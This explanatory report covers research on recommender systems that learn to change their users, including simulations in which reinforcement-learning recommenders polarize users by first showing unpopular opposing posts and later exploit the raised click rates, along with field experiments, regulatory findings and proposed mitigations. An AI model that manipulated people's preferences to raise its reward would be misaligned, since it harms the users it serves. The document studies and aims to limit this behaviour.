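In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero. The loss is the squared error, so predicting zero for both minimizes the loss at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and can be predicted exactly. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the loss now and removes 1 from it at the next step.

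The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the learner with REINFORCE and a γ of 0, so it should defect.

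### An outer loop that rewards patience

With ordinary training, learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts or selects learners according to their results. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. The researchers did not change the reward or the γ of 0.

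Many learners now failed, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusually patient learner, and frequent copying gives it more chances to spread.

In the dilemma, a learner that usually cooperates probably cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to score about 0 when the outer loop compares learners, while one that usually defects tends to score −0.5. The loop copies the cooperator, although no learner has been trained to value later rewards. This can happen even when the loop compares learners after every step, because their current rewards reflect their previous moves. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over each interval, cooperation emerged only when intervals were longer than one step.

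Some learners also failed the test, by cooperating instead of defecting, without an outer loop. They used Q-learning with a γ of 0, which in this task means keeping an average reward for each move and usually choosing the move with the higher average. In three of the first five runs, the learner cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time, and ten of all 30 runs failed. The failures occurred only with an artificial start, in which the learner had a made-up memory of a bad defection and its previous move counted as cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

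The learner gets stuck because its reward for defecting depends on its earlier moves. When it has been cooperating, its next defection earns 0.5, so defection starts to look good. If it keeps defecting, it earns −0.5 each time, its average reward for defection falls, and it returns to cooperating. Its averages include the consequences of its own earlier moves, although it cannot represent those consequences. A bandit in the two-topic example can come to favour topic B in a similar way.

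Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, in which several learners rotate through copies of the same environment, so a learner that makes a sacrifice in one copy leaves the benefit to the next learner. This remedy brought behaviour in both tests close to that of ordinary training, and every Q-learning run passed. But with ten learners and copying after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

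### The simulated news site

To see what these failures might mean for recommenders, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each visitor would choose, and the site put an article drawn from its predictions at the top of the page. Each time a type of user saw a type of article at the top, that type of user became more interested in it. Users also became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much they liked the article, so the types that the site served well made up a growing share of its traffic.

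The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, in which the most accurate recommenders replaced the least accurate every ten steps, and 20 trials without it. Each trial had 20 recommenders. With population-based training, recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically shrank to one type of user.

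Recommenders without the outer loop changed their users too, because the researchers had written the changes into the simulation. Compared with ordinary training, the outer loop led to more change where accuracy was above 60% and less where it was below. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of the incentive. However, an audience of one type is easier to predict, so the high accuracy may partly be a result of the change.

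The pattern also required a roughly even mix of users at the start and an audience whose makeup changed faster than its interests. Context swapping didn't help here because the copies of the site diverged, so recommenders kept moving to audiences that called for different recommendations.

### A diagram with hidden preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that are meant to look ahead, unlike those Krueger and colleagues studied. They represent the decision problem with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect squares for decisions, circles for uncertain facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a circle or diamond shows a causal effect, and an arrow into a square shows what information the system has when it decides.

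The simplest diagram of a recommender includes only its recommendations, its record of the user's responses and its rewards. It leaves out the user's interests, which Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform. Both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records of them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

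The diagram therefore needs another variable, θ, for preferences that the recommender can't observe. These affect what the user clicks on next, and recommendations may in turn affect them. This creates two kinds of route from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation → recorded response → reward
- recommendation → hidden preferences → later recorded response → later reward

Designers intend the short route. The long route gives the recommender what earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues calls an *instrumental control incentive* over the user's preferences. A system has this incentive over a variable if its decisions can affect its reward through that variable. A myopic system doesn't count the later reward, so the long route gives it no incentive.

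Such a route shows only that changing preferences could affect the reward. Changing them is what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental goal only if some particular change also raises the expected reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender has such a goal.

They say a recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't affect preferences. In the two-topic example, a policy trained with a γ of 0.9 shows B. This policy exploits tampering, because the same training would have produced a policy that shows A if showing B couldn't raise interest in it.

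The definition doesn't separate manipulation from education, because B could be astronomy. The definition also needs the condition that tampering is learnable, because otherwise it would cover a retrained click model. That model would make different choices if its posts had no effect on users, since it would be learning from different users, but its training doesn't reward it for changing them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that calculates its own reward. When a recommender persuades a person to click more, a click is still worth one point, but the person responds to posts differently. The person is part of the recommender's environment, not of the process that calculates its reward, so Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most fixes designed for reward tampering don't carry over.

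### Thirty political posts

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a learner would exploit tampering in a simulation. A recommender shows a user 30 posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point per click, and its γ of 0.999 makes the last post count almost as much as the first. It can see how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked on. The five users start with these chances of clicking:

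| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The researchers built in a polarizing effect, based on a study by Christopher Bail and colleagues which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Left-wing posts have the same effect on right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing posts. No click chance can exceed 75%.

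They trained the recommender with Q-learning on users picked at random and then evaluated it over 10,000 sessions with each user. It learned a policy with three phases, illustrated here for left-wing users:

- In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had.
- In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on.
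- In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often.

Right-wing users got the same phases with left and right swapped. The centrist mostly got posts that suited their initial preferences, because posts can't change a centrist in the simulation. The centrist serves as a control, because the recommender didn't run the polarizing phase on the one user where polarizing couldn't increase its reward. The three phases also appeared with four users who weren't in the training data.

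The recommender gave up clicks in the second quarter, which is close to the test reallyeli proposed. The opposing posts were unpopular, so immediate clicks on extreme posts can't explain this result.

The strength of the polarizing effect determines whether this pays. Suppose the recommender already knows that it has the strong left user, and each right-wing post raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a fixed percentage of its current value. The best plans are then:

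| Rise per opposing post | Best plan for 10 posts | Best plan for 30 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | no opposing posts, 4.0 clicks | no opposing posts, 12.0 clicks |
| 5% | no opposing posts, 4.0 clicks | 12 opposing posts first, 14.1 clicks |
| 10% | 2 opposing posts first, 4.1 clicks | 7 opposing posts first, 18.0 clicks |

Over 30 posts, showing a single opposing post increases total reward only if the effect exceeds about 2.6% per post. The simulation therefore shows that a recommender will learn to tamper with the user when the effect is strong enough, but not that real posts have effects that strong.

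The researchers also compared the learned policy with a bandit-like baseline, which shows random posts for the first third of the session and then only posts from the source with the best click rate so far. The two policies earned similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy, although a policy that didn't exploit tampering would have done about as well. The comparison is imperfect because ten random posts include about three from the opposing side on average, so the baseline polarizes its users by accident. A small difference in reward would also be harder to learn from noisy logs.

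They used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The neural-network version that companies are more likely to use might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering scored higher. Their result therefore shows which policy is best in this small world, but not whether a large system would find such a policy.

### A simulation in which clicks alone changed little

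Matthew Sparr's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, uses a richer model of opinion and a neural network. Each user has a position between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and posts fall into seven political categories. Users move towards posts close to their position and away from distant ones. Their opinions move more once they have clicked on many posts, and they may leave if they see too many posts they don't like.

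Sparr tested five recommenders on the same 1,000 simulated users:

| Recommender | What it does or earns points for | Posts clicked on | Users who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | shows random posts | 17% | 100% |
| Handmade rule | samples posts, then shows the most-clicked category | 61% | 20% |
| Ordinary reward | earns points for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Polarizing reward | earns points for clicks on far-left and far-right posts | 59% | 18% |
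| Depolarizing reward | earns points for clicks on the three most moderate categories | 51% | 23% |

The recommender with the ordinary reward shifted opinions only slightly, towards the positions where most left-wing and right-wing users had started. The recommender with the polarizing reward pushed users to both extremes. It first showed moderate users mild posts, which Sparr interprets as gaining their trust, and then showed them extreme ones. It lost almost half of the users in the centre. The recommender with the depolarizing reward drew users towards the centre.

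Sparr's results for the ordinary reward differ from those of Kasirzadeh and Evans because polarized users don't click more in Sparr's model. The chance of a click depends on the distance between the user's position and the post's, so a moderate who sees moderate posts clicks about as often as an extremist who sees extreme ones. Posts can change users in both models, but in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation polarized users click more, which makes them much more valuable to a recommender rewarded for clicks.

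The click rates for the ordinary and polarizing rewards also differ by only one percentage point. A company that tracked only clicks could hardly tell which reward its recommender was using, although one of them transformed its users' politics.

### What a real system would need

In all these simulations, the researchers wrote the rule by which posts change people. For a real service's long-run objective to reward changing users, posts would have to change them enough, and in a way that makes them more valuable to the platform. Field experiments are needed to measure how much feeds change real people, and the evidence on the polarizing effect Bail reported is mixed. Sparr cites another study in which exposure to opposing news outlets reduced people's dislike of the other side.

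zdgroff's objection that the effects are too small is weaker for a large platform. An effect of 0.1 percentage points on later click chances would pay for a loss of 0.3 clicks once more than 300 later posts counted. By Narayanan's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok sees more than that in a day. Detecting such an effect reliably when the click rate is around 40% takes about four million people in each of two comparison groups, which large services have. The effect would also have to last, and the training would have to count all those later posts.

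Most deployed systems count too few later items to reward changing the user. X's published score counts none, and the news recommender and product feed described earlier count the equivalent of fewer than ten. YouTube's REINFORCE system, with its horizon of 4 to 10 hours, could learn that a video leads to a long evening of watching, but not that it turns a viewer into a fan over several months.

Kuaishou's RLUR looks far enough ahead, since its γ of 0.95 per session gives later sessions a combined weight equal to 19 undiscounted sessions. However, it sets ranking weights and doesn't pick topics. It could learn that giving comments more weight brings someone back sooner, but it couldn't plan a series of right-wing posts. Spotify's 60-day method also looks far enough ahead, but it credits a podcast only with later listening to that podcast. It rewards shows that become habits, whether they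 suit an existing taste or create a new one, and gives no credit for a broader change in taste.

Logs also have to contain the recommendations that would change people. If the old recommender showed left-wing users a right-wing post 5% of the time, seven such posts in a row would occur by chance in about one of every 1.3 billion seven-post sequences. A method such as SlateQ can combine steps from different users, but it still needs some users who have already seen six of these posts in a row. YouTube's REINFORCE system is poorly suited to discovering a new sequence, because it corrects only for the current choice.

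Repeated retraining makes it less necessary for the original log to contain long runs of opposing posts. If showing a single opposing post already raises total long-term engagement, a system retrained on its own choices can show slightly more of them each time, and the next log will contain longer runs.

Finally, the system's state has to reflect the change in the user. If the inputs were only age and country, a user would look the same before and after being polarized, and training couldn't link the extra clicks to the earlier posts. Recommenders plausibly meet this condition because their inputs include the user's recent behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that removing this information would defeat the purpose of reinforcement learning.

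The record can still leave out what changed the user. SlateQ assumes that only the video a user picks affects the user's next state. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, seeing opposing posts polarizes users even if they don't click on them, and left-wing users click on only 10% of right-wing posts. A system with SlateQ's assumption would miss most of that effect.

Of the systems that companies have described, SlateQ on YouTube's home page probably comes closest to meeting all the conditions, although its horizon is undisclosed. It could plausibly learn to strengthen an interest by recommending videos that people pick and come back for. It is much less likely to learn to run a hidden campaign of unpopular posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook and other major platforms have already begun to use reinforcement-learning recommenders, but the Facebook papers they cite are about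 Horizon, the platform behind Facebook's notification system, and about controlling how often to deliver a product. Neither is evidence that Facebook used reinforcement learning to choose political posts. A commenter on zdgroff's post says that even the notification system could have an incentive to change preferences, depending on whether its inputs reflect them.

Selecting models by A/B test can reward changing users even if the model is trained on short-term returns and has no detailed user state. The company keeps the versions that score best after weeks or months, and this selection works like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Each version usually keeps the same users during a test, so it can benefit from changes it has made in them. Context swapping would mean moving users between versions during the test, but then the company couldn't tell which version had brought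 them back.

This selection is much weaker than population-based training, which compared up to 1,000 learners every few steps in the unit tests. A company compares far fewer versions, and each test gives little evidence of why one won. But a small advantage from changing users would still count towards the result, and engineers could choose the winner without knowing where that advantage came from.

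## What recommenders have been measured to do to people

Experiments on real users can measure effects that researchers had to assume in the simulations of user tampering. In most of these experiments, a random group sees posts in chronological order while everyone else keeps the platform's normal ranked feed. Others use a different algorithm to reorder the posts the platform selected.

Many of these studies express effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of a bell curve to about the 51st percentile.

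### Time spent and habit

According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms have kept some users on a chronological feed as a long-running experiment. Those users spent substantially less time on the service than users with the normal ranked feed and were less likely to keep coming back, and the gap lasted for months or years. Engagement prediction may not explain the whole gap, because the ranking formula includes many other terms.

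Academic researchers working with Meta got a similar result on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. Over three months, the users they moved to a chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platform and were less active.

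Changing what the ranking favours has had a much smaller effect on time spent than removing the ranking. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension that could alter their feeds. For six months from September 2024, the extension left the platforms' normal ranking in place for 2,729 of them and gave the rest one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, for example, and another added news from credible sources. Averaged over all five alternatives, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit and 19 seconds more on X than people with the normal ranking. The extension didn't work on phones, so a full launch could have larger effects.

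A longer visit doesn't prove that someone has formed a habit or lost control, since people also stay longer when they are enjoying themselves. *Digital Addiction*, a 2022 paper by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, tested for both problems in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers paid some participants to cut their social media use for a few weeks. These people still used it less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if social media use is habit-forming. Other participants got a tool for limiting their own future screen time, and they cut their use substantially although nobody paid them to. People with perfect self-control wouldn't need such a limit. The paper estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

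Their experiment covered whole apps, so the 31% can't be attributed to ranking. It does support one premise of the argument about long-run objectives, that what happens at one visit affects engagement at later ones. If use is habit-forming, a recommender trained on return visits is rewarded for strengthening the habit even if the user's interests never change. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026), an engagement-maximizing recommender produced addiction-like behaviour, but the users were simulated.

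Estimates of how many people have a serious problem with internet use depend heavily on the definition. Gajbhiye, in *Putting down your phone may have less to do with willpower*, summarizes a November 2026 review of existing studies by a *Lancet Psychiatry* commission. The commission estimates that problematic internet use may affect more than 10% of people worldwide, and that about 5% struggle with social media. One study from the pandemic years put problematic internet use at 25%, or 7.9% under stricter criteria. The commission names endless scrolling, autoplay and personalized recommendations together as features that make it hard to stop.

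### What people see

Guess and colleagues found that people with a chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Compared with chronological order, Facebook's ranking therefore showed people less from untrustworthy sources but more uncivil content. In the group that kept the normal Facebook feed, only about 3% of what people saw came from untrustworthy sources, according to figures collected by Cunningham (2023).

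*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023; published in a journal in 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for about 800 users with the tweets they would have seen in chronological order. The users rated tweets from both sets. The ranking selected more tweets that were emotionally charged or hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side.

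Milli and colleagues also asked people which tweets they valued. Earlier randomized tests at Twitter had shown that people spend more time with the ranked timeline, so their behaviour appears to favour it. But when asked directly, users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking had picked. A ranker can therefore increase engagement with political posts that people don't say they want. Because the study compared two lists at a single point in time, it can't show whether months of ranked tweets changed anyone's preferences.

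People can prefer a different selection of political tweets without rejecting recommendations. The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds* cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalized recommendations if they could.

The best-known evidence about YouTube concerns whether its recommendations lead viewers towards extreme videos. In *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2024), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used programs that first watched the videos real people had watched, so that YouTube would treat each program like the person it copied. One program then kept following the person's actual viewing history, while others chose only from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule.

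On average, the programs that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan content. When a program with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while the home page adjusted more slowly. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, viewing mostly reflects what people want to watch.

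The method separates YouTube's contribution from the viewer's better than earlier studies could, but it can't measure how recommendations change a viewer's tastes, because it uses programs, which have none. If recommendations had helped create a person's partisan tastes years earlier, the experiment would count those tastes as the person's own.

Models can also estimate how removing a ranking would redistribute attention. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for users and the prominent accounts they already retweet. Engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly across those accounts. It rises in about a third of the months studied, so the result of a short experiment could depend on when it ran.

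### Opinions and preferences

The 2020 Meta experiments are the standard evidence that feeds don't change political attitudes much. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on political knowledge, on how far apart people were on policy issues, or on affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other party. Two companion experiments, one that removed reshared posts and one that reduced posts from like-minded sources, also didn't significantly change polarization.

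Cunningham argues that commentators read too much into these results. The 95% confidence intervals on affective polarization were about 0.03 standard deviations either way, so the experiments ruled out larger effects but not smaller ones. Most participants answered the survey after about a month and a half of treatment. Their friends and families kept the normal feed, and Facebook had sharply reduced partisan content before the experiments began. Cunningham roughly estimates that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. A measured effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with a rise of 1.1 in American affective polarization over 40 years.

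He still doubts that social media caused most of that rise. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and from 1996 to 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries with the same platforms show no consistent trend in polarization. These observations limit how much recommenders can have contributed to polarization nationally, but they don't measure what a feed does to a particular person.

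An experiment on X found clearer effects, but only when users switched feeds in one direction. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nature Asia reports 4,965 participants. Some had used the chronological feed beforehand and others the ranked one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

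Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more, and their opinions on current issues moved to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

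Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in which accounts people followed. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media. People who saw it began following conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Turning off an algorithm therefore doesn't undo its earlier effects, so a null result from Meta's experiments doesn't rule them out. However, this explanation relies on comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment with people who hadn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

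X's recommendations led users to follow new accounts. Because X draws some of the posts it recommends from accounts a user follows, the new follows changed what it could recommend later. This is a measured case of auto-induced distributional shift.

For *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues built a video site that resembled YouTube and used real videos and recommendations. Across four experiments, they gave nearly 9,000 people either politically balanced recommendations or ones slanted to imitate a filter bubble or a rabbit hole. Even strong slants had only limited effects on policy attitudes. Participants used the site only briefly, so the results apply more to single episodes of watching than to years of personalized recommendations.

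Two experiments with altered feeds reduced affective polarization. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) moved hostile partisan posts down some participants' X feeds for ten days. The gap in warmth between the parties shrank by about 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and time spent on X didn't differ significantly between the groups. Stray and colleagues found that their five alternative feeds reduced polarization by about 1.5 degrees over several months. They estimate that polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long run, so the reduction was equivalent to reversing two and a half years of that rise.

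| Study | People | Comparison | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | more than 20,000 each on Facebook and Instagram | normal or chronological feed | 3 months | no significant effect; polarization changed by less than 0.03 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | ranked or chronological feed | 7 weeks | 4.7 points towards Republican priorities after switching on; no comparable effect after switching off |
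| Liu and colleagues | nearly 9,000 on a copy of YouTube | balanced or slanted recommendations | short-term | limited effects on policy attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | normal feed or fewer hostile partisan posts | 10 days | gap between parties down 2.1 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X | normal ranking or one of five alternatives | 6 months | gap down 1.5 degrees; polarization index down 0.027 standard deviations |

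The effect that Stray and colleagues detected (last row) is, in standard deviations, about the size of the margin of error in the Meta experiments (first row), so those experiments could easily have missed it. The Stray result also rests on fewer answers than the number of participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 stayed in the sample, and the final survey got 3,739 responses. The researchers found no significant difference between those who dropped out and those who stayed.

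These outcomes are mostly political, while the theory of user tampering predicts changes in whatever raises engagement, which might be a taste for short videos, an interest in celebrity gossip or the habit of opening the app at breakfast. Such things are closer to what a company rewards than attitudes to the other party are, but few field experiments have tested whether a feed changes them. Most of these studies would find no effect if a feed made people much fonder of gossip without altering their politics.

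### Well-being

Researchers have less evidence on well-being, and it seldom isolates the effect of ranking. Stray and colleagues tested less polarizing alternative feeds for six months and found no effect on well-being. People with those feeds reported slightly fewer positive experiences on social media than people with the normal ranking.

Removing a whole service has a larger effect. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook for about a month. Participants' reported well-being rose by roughly 0.09 standard deviations, and they used Facebook less afterwards. The experiment is often cited as evidence that Facebook increases polarization, but Cunningham points out that half of the measured effect on polarization came from a question about how often people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party. Participants' feelings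 about the parties didn't change significantly.

People were a little happier after leaving Facebook, but this does not show that its ranking had made them less happy, because leaving removed the feed, notifications, messages and friends' photos all at once.

### What courts and regulators have found

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent by ten votes to two and ordered them to pay $6 million. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley in court, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Dagens PS's *EU vill minska mobilberoendet* reports that Meta must pay 70% of the sum and that both companies said they would appeal. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) considers the amount insignificant for companies of that size but expects the verdict to influence how they design their products.

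The case concerned design that keeps young people on an app. The reported verdict doesn't single out ranking, autoplay or endless scrolling, so it isn't a finding against the recommender alone. A jury also decides whether a company is liable to one person, not how much a feed changes people on average.

The European Commission has investigated TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Act. The finding covers the interface and the recommender together, since the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications alongside the "highly personalised recommender system".

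IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) reports that the Commission accuses TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, including how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. Kuaishou counted more frequent app openings as a success for RLUR. A company can therefore try to raise the same retention measure that a regulator treats as a warning sign. The measure alone can't show whether people return because they enjoy the service or because they can't stop.

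In July 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram over their interfaces. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, reports that the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and that Meta could be fined up to $12 billion if it doesn't.

The Commission's finding of 6 November 2026 is the most relevant here because it concerns what TikTok's algorithm recommends. NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* also distinguishes it from the February finding on this basis. The Commission says that when a user repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss or body image, the system treats this as interest and recommends more of them. It says repeated exposure can increase sadness and anxiety and worsen eating disorders.

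The Commission also found TikTok's protections ineffective. StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok* reports that pressing the "not interested" button may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives watch time priority over the user's request to see less of something. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using watch time as a signal for recommendations. According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said users have direct control over what they see. The company can respond before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

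The mechanism the Commission describes doesn't require a long horizon, because a myopic model that predicts watch time would also recommend more weight-loss videos to someone who keeps watching them. If the finding becomes final, it will establish that TikTok failed to manage a risk from its recommender, but not that training rewarded the recommender for making anyone more anxious.

Five days later, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, published *Addictive online design* (2026), a review of existing research. It covers the business model behind addictive design, the features used, the psychology that makes them work, the risks to users and the effectiveness of policies. Its subject is design that captures attention, which includes more than ranking.

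### What these findings can't show about strategy

The experiments compare how feeds affect people, so they can't show why a system produces a particular feed. X's ranked feed moved some users' opinions to the right. That could happen because conservative activists' posts got more immediate replies, because engineers had adjusted the formula, or because the system had learned that people who follow activists come back more often. All three explanations are consistent with the 4.7-point change, but only the third involves a strategy for changing users. If the 2023 ranker was as myopic as X's published score, its training gave it no incentive to change users' opinions.

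A chronological feed is also a poor control for isolating the effect of a long-run objective. People who get one lose the ranking, much of the personalization and, on X, posts from accounts they don't follow, so even a myopic ranker would produce a difference between the groups.

An experiment that finds no effect over several weeks does not rule out slow change. If a feed increased polarization by 0.03 standard deviations every month and a half, and these increases added up, the total after ten years would be 2.4 standard deviations, more than twice the American increase over 40 years. Real effects are unlikely to add up like this. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users respond to platform changes over about three months, and think their six-month experiment captured the full effect. But the University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's authors works, says that deeper identities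 such as party identification may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

A longer experiment wouldn't solve the problem of the control group, since someone who has used a ranked feed for ten years can't return to the tastes they had before it. The X experiment came closest to measuring a first exposure, because some participants were using the chronological feed when it began. But they weren't new to X and may have used its ranked feed before.

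To test whether a long-run objective changes people more than a short-run one, a company would have to randomly assign users to two versions of a recommender that differ only in the discount factor γ, then survey both groups about their interests and opinions. No published trial appears to have done this. Detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations with 80% probability would take about 17,400 completed surveys per group, roughly the scale of Meta's 2020 experiments.

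A difference between the groups would show that the objective matters. To show that it had learned a strategy, the long-horizon version would also have to give up engagement early and regain it later from the people it had changed, as the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did. YouTube's three-week SlateQ test came close to this comparison, but the published results cover only what users did on YouTube.

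## Methods for limiting the incentive to change users

Without such a trial, nobody knows how strongly long-run training pushes a real recommender to change its users. Researchers have proposed ways to weaken or remove the incentive, but they have tested them mainly on simulated users.

### Keeping recommenders myopic

The simplest method is to train the recommender with the discount factor γ set to 0, which removes any reward for changing users now to get clicks later. The company loses the benefits of planning ahead, and feedback loops can still drive users' interests to extremes.

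In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why shortening the horizon helps in some cases and hurts in others. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult subject or slowly changing their politics. It also removes the incentive for some quick influence. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He hates the first one, which earns a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If showing him nothing earns 0, showing conspiracy theories earns less in total over one step, the same over two and more over three or longer. With an endless horizon, it earns more whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

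The researchers prove a general version for simple cases in which a user can change only once. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing the change always yields more total reward over a long enough horizon.

But a system with a short horizon can also miss the later harm from influencing users. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A myopic system keeps showing it, while a system with a longer horizon can learn to stop. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

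Setting the discount factor γ to 0 also doesn't guarantee that a service is myopic, because A/B tests on retention can reward long-term influence.

### Leaving out reward that comes through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon and change what counts towards the reward. A causal diagram with three parts shows the idea:

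```
recommendation ─────────────────→ clicks
       │                             ↑
       └───→ user's preferences ─────┘
```

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish a short route, in which a recommendation affects engagement directly, from a long one, in which it affects engagement by changing the user's preferences. A path-specific objective counts only the short route. Designers estimate what the user's preferences would have been under some default behaviour, then score each possible recommendation as if the user had those preferences. Changing the user's actual preferences doesn't affect the score, so the system gains nothing by doing it.

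In the earlier two-topic example with γ at 0.9, a system trained on the ordinary return shows B because doing so raises the user's interest in it. If the objective holds the chance of a click on B at its initial 0.3, B is worth only 3.0 clicks against 5.0 for A, and the system shows A. If a friend then gets the user interested in B and the click chance rises to 0.6, B is worth 6.0 clicks and the system shows B, responding to a change it had no incentive to cause.

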